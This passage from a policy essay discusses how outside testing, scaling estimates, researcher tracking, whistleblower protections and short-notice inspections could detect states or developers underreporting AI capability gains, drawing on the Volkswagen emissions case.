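Independent retesting helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove two diesel Volkswagens on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 35 times the American limit. Both models had passed the official laboratory test. Regulators then ran their own tests, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to using the cheating software described in section 5. The researchers succeeded because they changed the test conditions, so a replication team should also vary its benchmarks and not announce them in advance.

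They also needed no help from Volkswagen, since anyone can obtain a car and drive it. Outsiders can test released AI models in the same way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best score achievable with a given amount of pre-training FLOP. Repeating the estimate shows when that boundary moves. The paper also finds that testing a carefully chosen set of models gives nearly the same boundary with about a fifth of the testing.

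Such estimates would reveal if a panel's figure was far below the industry's visible progress, but they are too coarse to reveal one developer's underreporting. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some models turn compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as others, even after accounting for developer and release date. On a mathematics test, the difference is 186-fold. A developer that reported 3x when its true gain was 10x would not stand out amid that variation.

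Averages are only somewhat better. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study by Ho and colleagues behind the 3x figure found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to gains of 1.8x to 6.3x a year, so a state could report 2x when the true gain was 6x without contradicting the study.

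### Methods that nobody declares

Inspectors have little to measure if a state keeps a method out of both its declared runs and its released models. A training method can fit in a few pages of code, which makes it easier to hide than a large data centre. Barnett adds that governments which refuse to let inspectors into military data centres may also refuse access to classified research. Without that access, even a government with no secret programme would struggle to prove that it has none.

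Inspectors benefit when a method's advantage appears only in large runs, because its inventors need many chips to discover that advantage. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would therefore obstruct the discovery of such methods as well as their use. Where chip monitoring works, it also restricts secret research, but it does little against a method whose advantage already shows below 10^22 FLOP.

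Researchers are easier to track than ideas. Scher and colleagues cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to build a frontier model. The MIRI draft provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations. Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Tracking researchers would be much less useful for detection if AI systems could do the research themselves.

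People inside the programme know its findings, and insiders supplied the decisive evidence on both the European car cartel and Soviet whaling. The MIRI draft protects employees, contractors, officials and others who in good faith report violations, including falsified declarations. It forbids governments and employers from retaliating against them or their families, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and offers them asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues included these protections because the nuclear inspection system has no explicit equivalent.

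They also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. The case for payment is fairly strong in AI, since a researcher who reports a hidden gain may help lower the value of his own shares. For someone in a state laboratory, money would matter less than a safe way out of the country, and asylum helps only those who can reach the border.

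Confirming a whistleblower's report may require an inspection. Under the MIRI draft, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's request. The country could not empty a data centre in that time, but it could easily delete files. The inspected country must also have approved the inspectors, and the Council must agree to the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a search of its own laboratories.
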